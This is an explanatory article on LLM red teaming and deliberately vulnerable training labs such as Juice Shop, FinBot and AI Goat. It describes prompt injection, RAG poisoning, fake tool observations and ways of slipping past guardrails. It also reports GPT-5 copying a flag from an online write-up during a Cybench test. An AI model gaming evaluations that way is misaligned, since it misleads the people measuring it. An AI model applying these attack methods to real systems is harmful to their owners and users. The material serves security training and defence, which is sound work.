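# Open-source AI security consortia and shared testbeds for training LLM red teamers

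## What are LLM red teaming and vulnerable-by-design platforms?

LLM red teaming is the practice of attacking a large language model (LLM), or an application that runs on one, with permission, to find its failures before others do. An LLM is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, called a token. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Companies now connect these models to documents, mailboxes and databases, where a failure can do much more harm than an embarrassing answer. Security practitioners learn red teaming partly on vulnerable-by-design platforms, which are deliberately built with security flaws so that people can practise attacking and defending them.

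The "red" in red teaming comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers and had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. According to the paper, few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew of red teaming when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet less than a year later the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on the scope or structure of AI red teaming, or on how to judge its results. Two people who both claim to have red teamed a product may therefore have done quite different things. The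 paper also criticizes most AI red teaming for probing only the model and ignoring the system around it.

### Why ordinary software tests fall short

The developer of a shop's support chatbot, for example, writes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions on what the chatbot may discuss and what it must not reveal. When a customer sends a message, the application joins the system prompt, the message and any documents it has looked up into one stream of text, which the model then continues. Nothing in the text forces the model to treat some words as instructions and the rest only as information.

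Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's data separate so that the database never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that LLMs allow no such fix, because they only predict the next token and don't separate data from instructions. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to some text or by marking the untrusted parts, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate the flaw completely.

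Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares LLMs to old telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. A new standard in the 1980s fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, but LLMs have no such channel.

The same attack on an LLM application can succeed once and fail the next time, because most applications let the model pick each token partly at random. In ordinary software, a tester who finds a bug can usually write a check that fails every time until somebody fixes the code, but a tester of an LLM application has to estimate how often an attack works. If an attack works one time in twenty, a single attempt will miss it 95% of the time. Twenty independent attempts will still miss it about 36% of the time, and around sixty are needed to bring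 that below 5%. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit community that publishes security guidance and hosts open-source projects. Because of this randomness, its guide *AI security testing* recommends running each test several times and reporting how often the attack worked, instead of a single pass or fail. The guide also warns against dismissing a severe outcome because it was rare.

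The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, caution that the rate describes a single session and may differ in another. Its usefulness also depends on whether the attacks test the relevant risks. If a banking chatbot resists a thousand attacks unrelated to banking, that is very little evidence that it handles accounts safely.

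### Prompt injection, and the systems that spread it

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application. For example, a car dealership might tell its chatbot never to quote prices. A visitor then writes a message disguised as a change of company policy, and the chatbot offers a new car for a trivial sum. OWASP uses this case to show why testers must know the business they are testing. The same sentence from another chatbot might be harmless, but here somebody has to ask whether the offer binds the dealer.

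Prompt injection is indirect when it arrives through data that the model reads. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses an LLM to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The candidate never uses the recruiter's system, and the recruiter sees only a strong recommendation.

Jailbreaking is a related term, and sources differ on how to distinguish it from prompt injection. *SoK* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, defines prompt injection by its mechanism (attacker text overrides the instructions of an application or a user) and a jailbreak by its goal and target. Under these definitions, a role-play that gets a bare model to produce forbidden content is a jailbreak but not an injection, since there were no instructions to override. Getting a support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection, even though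 only the company would object to the output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the term more loosely and says jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is one of three common designs that create more openings for indirect injection. A RAG system fetches documents from a store and gives them to the model to answer from, as when a company assistant looks up the holiday policy before replying. Anyone who can edit the policy page can therefore put text into the model's input. OWASP's test procedure is to plant a trial instruction in a document, load the document by the normal route, confirm that a realistic question retrieves it, and only then check whether the model follows the instruction. Confirming retrieval first lets the tester distinguish a model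 that resisted the attack from a search function that never delivered it.

An agent is an LLM system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. If an email assistant can send messages as well as summarise them, an attacker can trick it into forwarding the mailbox, not just into writing a false summary. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data through servers that describe what each tool does. These descriptions become part of the model's input, so an attacker can also use a malicious description to manipulate the agent.

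Developers defend LLM systems with guardrails, which are checks outside the model that block or alter inputs, outputs or tool calls. Guardrails that look for suspicious wording are fragile. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study in which tricks such as invisible characters got past widely deployed guardrails in up to 100% of cases. David C has more confidence in fixed limits on what the system can do. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges at that moment than the stranger would. A learner therefore needs to know how to get text past the filter and how to find out what the model can reach after that.

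### Security red teaming and safety red teaming

Safety red teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful content. Someone then has to judge how harmful the replies are. *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an exercise in which 324 people tried to draw offensive and harmful replies from several dialogue models, mostly on themes such as discrimination, hate speech and violence.

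Security red teaming tries to make an application leak data or act without authority, for example by showing one customer another's invoice or approving a payment that nobody authorised. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say the most important distinction in this area is between attacks that only elicit unsafe text and attacks that change what an application does. Which kind an attack is depends more on the system than on the attack's wording. In a chatbot with no tools, a jailbreak produces text that breaks the provider's policy, but in a connected agent the same jailbreak can become a command to read, send or execute something.

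Vulnerable-by-design platforms mostly teach security red teaming rather than red teaming for harmful behaviour, partly because a program can check whether a secret leaked or a payment went through, while deciding whether a paragraph is hateful requires a judge. The two kinds also draw on different people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists subject-matter experts, crowdworkers and automated methods as the usual sources of red teaming for harmful behaviour. For agents, OWASP asks for teams that combine knowledge of machine learning with experience of offensive security. It also recommends testing the ordinary software around the model, because an MCP server can have the same web flaws as any other server.

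### The OWASP Top 10 lists

These platforms take much of their vocabulary from the OWASP Top 10 lists, which rank the main security risks for a type of system. The original list covers web applications. The list for LLM applications first came out in 2023, and security teams use it as a checklist of what a red team exercise should cover, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

The current edition dates from August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, lists prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means that an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. The remaining entries, in order, are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (requests that exhaust the service or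 run up its bill), misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the numerical index that RAG searches), and improper output handling. Hidden context includes the system prompt, and OWASP advises assuming that attackers can discover it and keeping passwords out of it.

OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of experts contributed to the edition and that it draws on thousands of real incidents. These are the project's own figures. If the incident data are sound, they matter for training because earlier rankings relied on practitioners' impressions.

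OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. Its main threats include agent behaviour hijacking, tool misuse, and the abuse of identities and privileges. A third list, for MCP, is still a beta in pilot testing. It includes exposed access tokens, tool poisoning (an attacker compromises a tool or its output to mislead the model), and "shadow" servers that staff set up without the security team's knowledge.

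### Why learners need a target of their own

Attacking a live system without permission is unlawful under laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act, which make unauthorised access to computers an offence. It is less settled how such laws treat someone who only types sentences into a public chatbot, so a beginner who practises on one takes an avoidable legal risk. A live system may also hold real customers' data, so a successful attack would harm the people the tester is supposed to protect.

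Live systems are also poor targets for training because they can change without notice. The provider can update the model, and the developer can rewrite the system prompt or add a guardrail. A learner whose attack worked on Monday and fails on Tuesday cannot know whether the attack was weak, the model's output varied by chance, or the target changed. A shared testbed is a target that many people can attack under the same conditions, whether they run it locally or use a hosted version. This removes at least some of the uncertainty.

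Many testbeds are capture the flag (CTF) exercises, in which a successful attack reveals a secret string called the flag. For example, the designer might place the flag in a chatbot's system prompt and tell the model to keep it secret. If the flag appears in a reply, the attack worked. This test is easy to run and its result is unambiguous, but it shows only that the attack succeeded once, not how often it would succeed if repeated.

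A vulnerable-by-design platform is a target with deliberately planted flaws. Learners know the flaws are there, and can usually install the platform, read its code and try to repair it. Examples include FinBot, which OWASP describes as a capture-the-flag application for practising agent security in a controlled environment, and AI Goat, from a group called the AI Security Consortium. Newcomers often confuse these platforms with hosted challenge sites, prize competitions and attack tools. On a hosted challenge site, such as Dreadnode's Crucible, the operator runs the targets, and players send attacks over the internet and submit flags, often without seeing the underlying systems.

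In a prize competition, entrants attack a real model and earn money for finding failures that nobody planted and perhaps nobody knew about. The competition mainly produces information for the model's developer, though entrants may also learn from it. Some model providers run bug bounties after release on similar terms, but with no closing date.

Red teamers use attack tools to test a target. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA that runs ready-made probes against a model. PyRIT, from Microsoft, is another attack tool. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes more elaborate tools that work in a loop. One model writes an attack, the target replies, a second model judges the reply, and the first model uses that verdict to try again. People can practise using such tools on a vulnerable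 platform.

### What practice has to achieve

Many of the groups behind these platforms are consortia, meaning groups that pool work on AI security across employers. The term covers foundations, company alliances and very small projects, so it is a poor guide to size. Membership figures can also be a poor guide. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, which publishes the LLM and agent lists, announced 30,000 members in September 2026, but that number counts its LinkedIn followers. Day to day, a platform needs maintainers, the people who review changes to an open-source project and keep it working.

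The case for these platforms starts from a gap in knowledge. David C observes that even experienced web security people misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it behaves like SQL injection. An hour with a chatbot that reveals its secret only on the fourth identical request would probably correct that. But a professional test involves much more than the attack. OWASP's general procedure begins with agreeing the scope, understanding the system and working out who might threaten it, and it ends with rating the risks, planning repairs and testing again. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the designer has settled most of that in advance. The player knows that a flaw exists, that attacking it is allowed and what success looks like. Majumdar and colleagues object to the whole spirit of such exercises. They argue that red teaming should ask what a team did, or failed to do, that could lead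 to failure in the real world, rather than hunt for as many clever "gotcha" flags as possible. The question that matters for anyone who builds, funds or assigns these exercises is empirical: do shared targets built by communities produce people who can test real systems?

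## How did deliberately vulnerable software become a way to teach AI security?

Deliberately vulnerable software is about twenty years older than the first LLM targets, and most of its conventions come from web security. On 24 October 2002, OWASP released WebMaven, a small web application with deliberate flaws. William Hau proposed three uses for it in *OWASP WebGoat release WebMaven v1.0* (2002): training, testing scanners that search websites for flaws, and serving as a honeypot, a decoy for real attackers. Hau asked users to send their scanner results to a shared database, and wrote that the team's own tests had shocked them. He called the release a proof of concept and asked for volunteers to build a better one.

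The better one, WebGoat 2, reached beta 25 days later. Jeff Williams and Bruce Mayhew of Aspect Security wrote it. Mark Curphey (2002) explained in *OWASP WebGoat V2* that most people had Linux or Windows running at home, but very few had an internet bookshop to play with. WebGoat, whose name is a pun on "scapegoat", gave them a website they could attack legally on their own computers.

WebGoat was designed mainly around guided lessons, each of which explains a flaw and then requires the learner to exploit a working example of it. OWASP's *Section 2* describes a lesson in which the learner uses SQL injection to steal fake credit card numbers. Learners who get stuck can turn on hints, or look at the cookies, parameters and Java code behind the page. A scorecard tracks their progress, according to OWASP's archived project page. Anyone could write a new lesson and submit it for the next release.

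All of this happened without a plan. In a recollection published by Veracode, OWASP's founder says that people joined and immediately started working on whatever concerned them most. OWASP still introduces WebGoat with the original reason for building it, which is that few people have an online bookshop or bank to practise on.

### Difficulty levels and a realistic shop

Ryan Dewhurst wrote Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA) as a first-year student, according to InfoSec Institute's *Ryan Dewhurst*. He released version 1 on 20 May 2009 and added difficulty levels four days later. Writing as ethicalhack3r in *DVWA v1.0.5 released!* (2009) and earlier news posts, he described three settings: low had no security, medium had some, and high was "Unhackable (hopefully)". He also added a way to view the source code, so learners could break an insecure version of a page and then read how a more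 secure version differed.

The deliberate flaws needed debugging too. According to the change log for June 2009, a user named Teodor Lupan helped make SQL injection possible at the medium level, where it evidently hadn't worked before.

An early commenter on Darknet's *Damn Vulnerable Web App* (2009), a notice on a hacking news site, complained that the exploits were all very old and asked for harder material. The next day he wrote that he wished he'd had something like it when he started out. DVWA also left room for people who had outgrown the exercises. According to *Damn Vulnerable Web Application*, the project's README (the introductory file in a code repository), the software intentionally includes undocumented flaws as well as documented ones.

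Björn Kimminich started Juice Shop in September 2014 because his employer needed a more modern training target. The old one dated from a time when servers built each page in full, whereas newer sites ran much of their code in the browser. OWASP's *Why the Juice Shop exists* adds that many existing targets were very rudimentary. Kimminich wanted one that could pass for a real business, so he built a working online juice shop that lacked only real payment and delivery.

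Juice Shop also makes learners explore to find the exercises, whereas WebGoat leads them from lesson to lesson. When a player's exploit succeeds, the application notifies them at once and records the exploit on a score board. The score board is hidden, and finding it is one of the easiest of the 102 challenges. OWASP accepted the project in September 2016. An extension for running capture-the-flag events followed in 2017, and OWASP promoted the project to flagship, its highest maturity level, in July 2018.

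Other developers applied the format to cloud computing and kept "goat" in their projects' names. CloudGoat, from Rhino Security Labs, sets up Amazon cloud accounts with faulty permissions, and Madhu Akula's Kubernetes Goat does something similar for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across many machines. By the time ChatGPT appeared, security practitioners could guess a project's purpose if its name included "goat" or "damn vulnerable".

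### The first LLM targets

GitHub user dhammon created a repository called AI Goat on 15 July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. He wrote in the README, which the repository index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, that he built it partly to learn about LLM development, and that many company security teams might not be equipped for LLM security because the tools and learning resources were still immature. He recommended that players start with a draft of OWASP's first list for LLM applications.

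This AI Goat has two challenges. In the first, a chatbot holds the flag in its instructions and the player must get the chatbot to reveal it. In the second, a bot turns the player's question into a web address, fetches the page and returns its title. The README then raises the question of what else the bot might be able to reach on the network. Someone trained on web applications would recognise this as server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf.

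Everything runs on the player's own computer, with no sign-up and no cloud fees. The model is Vicuna, which researchers derived from Meta's LLaMA. It takes up roughly 8 GB, needs a machine with at least 16 GB of memory, and may take 30 seconds to answer. The README also warns that the model sometimes generates fake flags, a warning no web target had needed. Players therefore have to check each flag on the scoring page.

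Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent also dates from 2023. According to Ecosyste.ms, it adapts a challenge that the security company WithSecure set for the capture-the-flag competition at BSides London, a hacker conference. The target is a chatbot that uses a pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought, names an action such as a database lookup, receives the result as an observation, and repeats. Because all of this is text in a single stream, an attacker can type a fake observation into the chat, and the model may treat it as a real tool result.

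Commercial trainers soon followed. SecureFlag's *New prompt injection labs* (2023) announced exercises for developers that November. PortSwigger, which makes the web testing tool Burp Suite, added LLM labs to its online academy by about early 2024, when the newsletter tl;dr sec's *Cloud Threat Landscape, Web LLM Security Labs, Azure Logs Primer* listed them. The accompanying lesson, *Web LLM attacks*, compares attacking an LLM integration to exploiting SSRF, since both use one system to reach another that the attacker can't access directly. The method it teaches is mostly ordinary web testing applied to a chatbot. Testers find everything that feeds text to the model, work out which data and functions the model can use, and then probe those.

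### Three projects called AI Goat

In 2024, the cloud security company Orca Security released its own AI Goat, which is unrelated to dhammon's. Learners deploy it on Amazon SageMaker, a service for building and running machine-learning models. Its flaws come from OWASP's list of machine-learning risks, which is separate from the LLM list, so learners may get very little practice in prompt injection. An attacker might instead find exposed credentials or a misconfigured service, or poison the data that a model learns from. Orca meant it for AI engineers as well as security staff.

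The third AI Goat, the one later sections examine, comes from the AI Security Consortium. According to its website, Farooq Mohammad and Nalinikanth M created it and first showed it publicly at SecConf 2025 in Hyderabad that July. The website puts a trademark sign after the name, although two unrelated projects used it first. This AI Goat is a local training application with attack labs, capture-the-flag challenges and, like DVWA, three security levels.

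Lists of training resources mix up the projects named "AI Goat". Ecosyste.ms collects the descriptions that various lists give for dhammon's repository. One describes it as an LLM exercise "built on AWS", which sounds like Orca's project, since dhammon's runs locally. Another mentions ten challenges, but the README describes two. A reader who sees "AI Goat" in a course outline or on a CV needs to ask whether it means two chatbot puzzles from 2023, a cloud deployment with poisoned data, or a set of LLM labs from 2025.

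### From chatbots to agents

OWASP released FinBot as a demonstration in 2025 and as a full platform in April 2026. Helen Oakley and Allie Howe created and lead the project. OWASP's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* calls it the "Juice Shop for Agentic AI". Like Juice Shop, FinBot gives learners a simulated business to attack, in this case a financial-services application. It also replaces a target that products had outgrown, as Juice Shop did, because a chatbot that only guards a secret can't teach much about agents that handle money. The comparison was aspirational at first, because early FinBot covered only goal manipulation, meaning attacks that change what an agent is trying to achieve. Juice Shop now has more than a hundred challenges on many kinds of flaw.

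Juice Shop's challenges have also changed with chatbot technology. Kimminich (2020) announced a support chatbot in *Release Notes v12.0.0*, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. The bot used an older kind of language processing, and whoever ran the shop could supply its training data and a default response. It had two challenges, "Bully Chatbot" and "Kill Chatbot". In version 20, released in May 2026, the developers removed the bot and both challenges and added new challenges that need an LLM, according to the release notes (OWASP, 2026).

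The new chatbot has a tool that issues discount coupons, and its system prompt sets strict conditions for using it. The player first has to get any coupon. A harder challenge is to get one worth at least 50%, although the system prompt sets a maximum of 10%. In twelve years the shop has gone from having no bot, to a simple conversational bot, to an LLM that can issue discounts.

GitHub made a similar change in its Secure Code Game, a free course in which players exploit and fix vulnerable code. The first season, released in March 2023, did not cover LLMs. The third taught players to attack a language model and then harden it. The fourth, from 2026, is about an agent called ProdBot. The game's creator says in GitHub's *Hack the AI agent* that the idea came from OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can read a user's inbox, run commands and write its own plugins. It impressed him, and he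 then began to wonder what a poisoned web page could make it do.

ProdBot gains new abilities over five levels:

- At level 1 it runs commands inside a restricted workspace.
- At level 2 it can also browse a simulated web.
- Level 3 connects it to MCP servers for stock quotes, browsing and cloud backup.
- Level 4 adds ready-made automation plugins and a memory that lasts between sessions.
- Level 5 has six specialised agents working together.

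In every level, the player types ordinary sentences to try to get ProdBot to reveal the contents of password.txt. Each upgrade to ProdBot gives the player another way to attack it, and GitHub says the levels mirror how real AI tools develop.

Some practice targets read documents, which places them between the chatbots and the agents. Xakep, a Russian security magazine, surveyed free practice tools in April 2026 and recommended DVAIA, which it described as similar to DVWA but made for attacks on LLM and RAG systems. Learners can hide instructions in a PDF, a Word file or an image containing text, or give the application a malicious web address. DVAIA also has a section on attacking the retrieval system.

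The move from chatbot to retrieval to agent is only roughly chronological. Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent was already an agent in 2023, and PortSwigger's early labs included a chatbot that could delete customer accounts. But agents were harder to practise on then. According to SourcePulse's *damn-vulnerable-llm-agent*, an automated summary of the project, the agent required GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo to use tools reliably. A learner with a weaker model couldn't easily tell whether an attack had failed or the model had called the tool incorrectly. In 2026, Xakep published instructions for running the same agent with a small model on the reader's own machine. Cheaper models that could use tools probably helped spread agent targets as much as any change in what people wanted to teach.

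OWASP's ranking of risks has shifted in the same direction. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list for LLM applications, according to a comparison by the security consultancy Citadelo. The rise suggests that practitioners have become more worried about the actions models can take, which the newer targets let people practise exploiting. It is weaker evidence that actual attacks have changed, because incident data count for only 25% of the ranking and a community vote still carries the most weight.

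### What the borrowed formats brought

A familiar name makes a new project easy to explain. Xakep explained DVAIA to its readers just by comparing it with DVWA. The familiar formats also let trainers keep practices they already trusted, such as running the target on your own machine, starting at the easy level, taking a hint when stuck and proving success with a flag.

Borrowing a name doesn't seem to be enough to attract a large audience. dhammon's AI Goat had 299 stars on GitHub in February 2026, according to SourcePulse's *ai-goat*. (A star is a public bookmark, so it measures interest rather than use.) OWASP's page for Juice Shop showed 14,578 stars and 173 contributors that September. Adding LLM challenges to Juice Shop therefore reached far more people than reusing the Goat name did, and many of those people had probably come to learn about web security.

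Those newcomers may also bring the wrong expectations. OWASP's *Injection*, a chapter of the Juice Shop guide, groups the chatbot challenges with the SQL injection ones, a pairing that David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers misleading. The hints show how different the two are. Players are told to attempt SQL injection by finding the right entry point and crafting a particular kind of database query, but to get a coupon from the chatbot by trying to convince it that they meet the conditions.

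A planted SQL injection flaw behaves the same way every time. An input that broke Dewhurst's medium level would break it on any computer running the same version of the software. A model's weakness is a tendency, so even the right prompt sometimes fails. PortSwigger warns in the instructions for its indirect injection exercise, *Lab*, that it has tested its solutions extensively but can't guarantee how the live chat will respond, and that learners may have to rephrase their prompts. If thirty students send a prompt that works 80% of the time, about six will see it fail and may abandon the right idea. A student with a poor idea may get lucky and conclude that it was good.

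The tendency also depends on the model. Juice Shop's new challenges work only if whoever runs the application connects an LLM of their choice, so two classes can attempt the same two-star challenge in the same version and face quite different levels of difficulty. dhammon avoided this by having everyone download the same model, but that model responds slowly and is becoming outdated.

The flaws a designer can plant reliably are in the software around the model. In the coupon challenge, the 10% limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, and the coupon tool accepts whatever number the model passes to it. That missing check is as fixed as any SQL injection flaw, and only the earlier step of getting the model to pass 50% depends on chance. A learner who spends the whole session on clever wording could win the coupon without noticing that the shop's software didn't enforce the limit.

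DVWA's high level is the hardest part of the old format to reproduce in an LLM lab. Dewhurst could try to write a page that nobody could break and show the learner its code. An LLM lab can make its top level harder, but it has no unbreakable system prompt to show. It could instead show a limit enforced outside the model. PortSwigger tells developers to treat any function the model can call as open to the public, and to put access controls in the application. In Juice Shop, that would mean a coupon tool that refuses discounts above 10%, whatever the chatbot requests.

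## How does a vulnerable chatbot lab work?

AI Goat, a lab from the AI Security Consortium, runs entirely on the learner's computer. Versions before 2.0 simulate an online shop whose chatbot, Cracky, can browse products, look up orders and answer questions from a collection of documents. *AIGoat*, a guide by Farooq Mohammad on the project's website, describes the shop as a complete application with customers, orders and reviews. Almost all information about the design comes from the project itself, including claims about how well each defence works.

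Learners start with guided labs, which supply example prompts and explain what to look for, then move on to challenges that award points. The project's documents give inconsistent counts of these exercises. Mohammad's guide puts the number of labs at nine, but its table adds up to 17. AI Goat's *Security Challenges*, an older page, lists eight challenges worth 2,900 points, while the later version has nine worth 2,100, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. The labs use the numbering from OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications, which is no longer current.

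### One message, from browser to flag

According to the AI Security Consortium's *AIGoat*, the project's README, and Mohammad's guide, a message takes roughly this route:

1. The learner logs in to the shop as alice, one of four ready-made accounts, and types a question into the chat window. The browser sends it to a server program on the same computer.
2. The server checks who sent the message. At login it gave the browser a signed token, which the browser attaches to every later request. A valid signature shows that the message came from alice's account, but not that it is harmless.
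3. The message enters the defence pipeline, a series of checks that depends on the level the learner has chosen. The lowest level has no checks.
4. If the learner has switched on the knowledge base, the server searches it for relevant documents. A small embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A database called ChromaDB then finds the documents whose numbers are most similar, five of them by default.
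5. The server combines Cracky's system prompt, the question and the documents, and passes the result to Mistral 7B, an LLM with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A program called Ollama runs the model on the learner's machine.
6. Output checks examine the reply and may edit or replace it, again depending on the level.
7. In a challenge, an evaluator decides whether the attack succeeded. If it did, the server adds a flag to the reply, and the learner submits the flag for points.

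The signed token helps the server but not the model. As Mohammad notes in *Understanding Prompt Injection*, no cryptographic boundary separates alice's words from the shop owner's in the text the model receives.

### Three levels of defence

A switch in the shop's navigation bar sets the level of defence. At level 0, messages go straight to the model and replies come back unfiltered.

Level 1 adds four components. An input validator strips known injection patterns, and an intent classifier labels messages as benign or malicious. A policy engine enforces business rules, and an output moderator filters replies that contain sensitive data. According to the README, the output filtering also removes HTML, masks card numbers, hides email addresses and shortens long replies.

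Level 2 uses NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA framework for controlling LLM applications, with rules written in Colang. The input rules cover injection, jailbreaks, sensitive data, social engineering and off-topic requests. The output rules cover personal data, leaked system prompts, HTML and invented facts. If an input rule blocks a message, the model never receives it and the learner gets a ready-made refusal.

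In *Getting Started with AI Goat*, Mohammad tells learners to find an attack that works at level 0, which has no defences, and then send exactly the same message at levels 1 and 2. The guide calls this the "core learning loop". The level 0 result gives the learner a baseline, so if the attack then fails at level 1, the learner has reason to look at the defences. Someone who began at level 2 and got a refusal wouldn't know whether the guardrails had stopped the attack or it would have failed without them.

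The learner can then try to get around the defences. Mohammad expects some attacks to get past level 1 if the learner rephrases them, disguises the wording or spreads the request over several messages. Spreading it out can work because each message looks innocent by itself, so a check for suspicious patterns in single messages finds nothing.

However, the comparison doesn't show which defence stopped the attack, because moving up a level changes both the system prompt and the checks around the model. The README lists security rules in the prompt at level 1 and stricter limits at level 2. Mohammad's two guides also differ on what happens to much the same message at level 1. In one, the intent classifier blocks it. In the other, the expected result is that Cracky refuses or gives a partial answer, which would mean the message had reached the model. Sending the message ten times would help tell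 these explanations apart, because a fixed pattern check gives the same result every time and a model's refusal may not.

Results from a hosted contest suggest how much layered defences add to the difficulty. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day capture-the-flag event that HackerOne, a bug bounty company, ran with the training company Hack The Box. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took an active part. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the final one, which had several steps of defence. Some of that drop may be due to players running out of time or interest. A task that 98% of players solve can introduce an idea but is almost useless for identifying who is good at red teaming. AI Goat's level 0 has the same limitation if Mohammad is right that every attack in the labs works there.

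### Poisoning the document store

AI Goat includes an editor that lets learners change the knowledge base Cracky reads. In the poisoning exercise, learners write a fake shop policy that contradicts the real one, for example on refunds. They then press a button, and the server converts the document into numbers and stores them in ChromaDB.

Next, the learner switches on retrieval in the chat window and asks an ordinary question about refunds. The question and the false policy are about the same subject, so their numbers are similar and the search returns the document. The server adds it to the prompt, and Cracky presents it as the shop's policy. In Mohammad's example, Cracky approves a refund and gives a confirmation number the attacker made up.

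Nalinikanth M's *RAG Poisoning Explained* attributes the weakness to the model treating retrieved text as trusted context. As in other indirect injections, the attacker doesn't need to be in the conversation, so checking the customer's message helps much less. indepth.dev's *Building Model Armor* makes the same point about input checks in general and recommends checking the output separately.

AI Goat's level 1 checks the output, but mostly for card numbers, email addresses, HTML and the like. A politely worded false refund policy contains none of these, so the attack could well get past level 1 unless the policy engine has a rule about refunds.

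Nalinikanth M suggests five defences. Four of them scan documents for hidden instructions, instruct the model to ignore such instructions, or monitor for strange output. These do little against a document that simply states something false. The fifth, recording where each document came from and how far to trust it, would help against both hidden instructions and false statements.

A learner can also mistake a setup error for a successful defence. If they forget to press the sync button, the false document never enters the search database. If they leave retrieval switched off, the server doesn't search at all. Either way, Cracky answers without using the false policy, and the learner may conclude that the model resisted the attack. OWASP's rule of confirming retrieval before testing the model prevents this mistake.

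The exercise makes the attacker's job easier than it would usually be, because most attackers can't directly edit a company's policies, although they may have other ways in. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024), a security firm's report on a real question-answering app, points out that people want RAG systems to search websites, comments and documents from users. It concludes that any sufficiently useful RAG system will index some misleading or malicious content. AI Goat's data-poisoning labs are closer to this situation, because learners plant false information in product reviews and tips.

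A small collection of documents helps the attacker too. A search that returns five documents from a store of five will include the poisoned one whatever the question. aminerj's *Document poisoning in RAG systems* describes a separate local lab in which poisoning succeeded 95% of the time against five documents. The developer calls this the best case for an attacker, who would need proportionally more poisoned documents in a larger collection. Checking for unusual documents as they entered the store cut the success rate to 20%. These are one developer's results on a tiny collection, but they suggest that learners should practise defending the store as well as the chat window.

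### How the lab decides that an attack worked

Each of AI Goat's nine challenges has its own evaluator, server code that checks whether the learner has carried out the exploit. Designers of such labs can base this check on the text of the chatbot's reply, a change in the system, or a second model's assessment.

The simplest evaluator uses a string match, which searches the reply for particular text, such as a password from the system prompt. It is quick and always gives the same result for the same reply. But it misses a password that the model has spelled backwards or split up with spaces, which an attacker could easily reconstruct. It can also count a refusal as a success if the refusal repeats the forbidden phrase. An evaluator that checks only for text in the format of a flag would accept the fake flags that models sometimes make up.

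An evaluator can instead look for a change of state, such as a deleted account or a refund in the shop's records. This is better evidence that an attack affected the application, because a text reply alone doesn't count as success. But it can miss harm caused by the text itself. Mohammad describes the fake refund only as text in Cracky's reply, so a check of the order records would presumably find nothing wrong, even though a real shop might have to dispute the refund with a customer who had a confirmation number.

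Checking the state can also produce false successes, because a learner may cause the change without attacking the model. AI Goat's setup guide prints the administrator's password, so a learner could log in and make some changes by hand. Designers therefore need to check how the change happened. Juice Shop, which tracks progress on the server, also estimates the probability that a learner cheated on each solved challenge, according to OWASP.

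Some successful attacks produce no fixed wording to search for and change nothing in a database. In AI Goat's misinformation labs, for example, learners try to get Cracky to invent product certifications and safety data, which it could phrase in many ways. A second model can judge the reply against a written description of success. This judge can recognize paraphrases, but it may mistake a hypothetical example for a real claim or give different verdicts on the same reply. The attacker can also influence the text the judge reads, so a prompt injection may work on the judge too. People therefore need to check a sample of its verdicts.

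### Flags that learners can't copy

After an evaluator accepts an attack, the server has to issue a flag. In dhammon's earlier AI Goat, the flags are fixed strings in the source code, and the README on Ecosyste.ms gives their line numbers for anyone who wants to change them. A player could read the flags there and score without carrying out an attack.

Published solutions cause a similar problem because people and AI agents can copy flags from them. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested AI agents on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had retrieved a flag from an online write-up and submitted it.

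The consortium's AI Goat generates its flags with a hash-based message authentication code (HMAC). This function combines a secret key with a message to produce a string that nobody can feasibly work out without the key. In simplified form:

flag = HMAC(alice's secret, name of the challenge)

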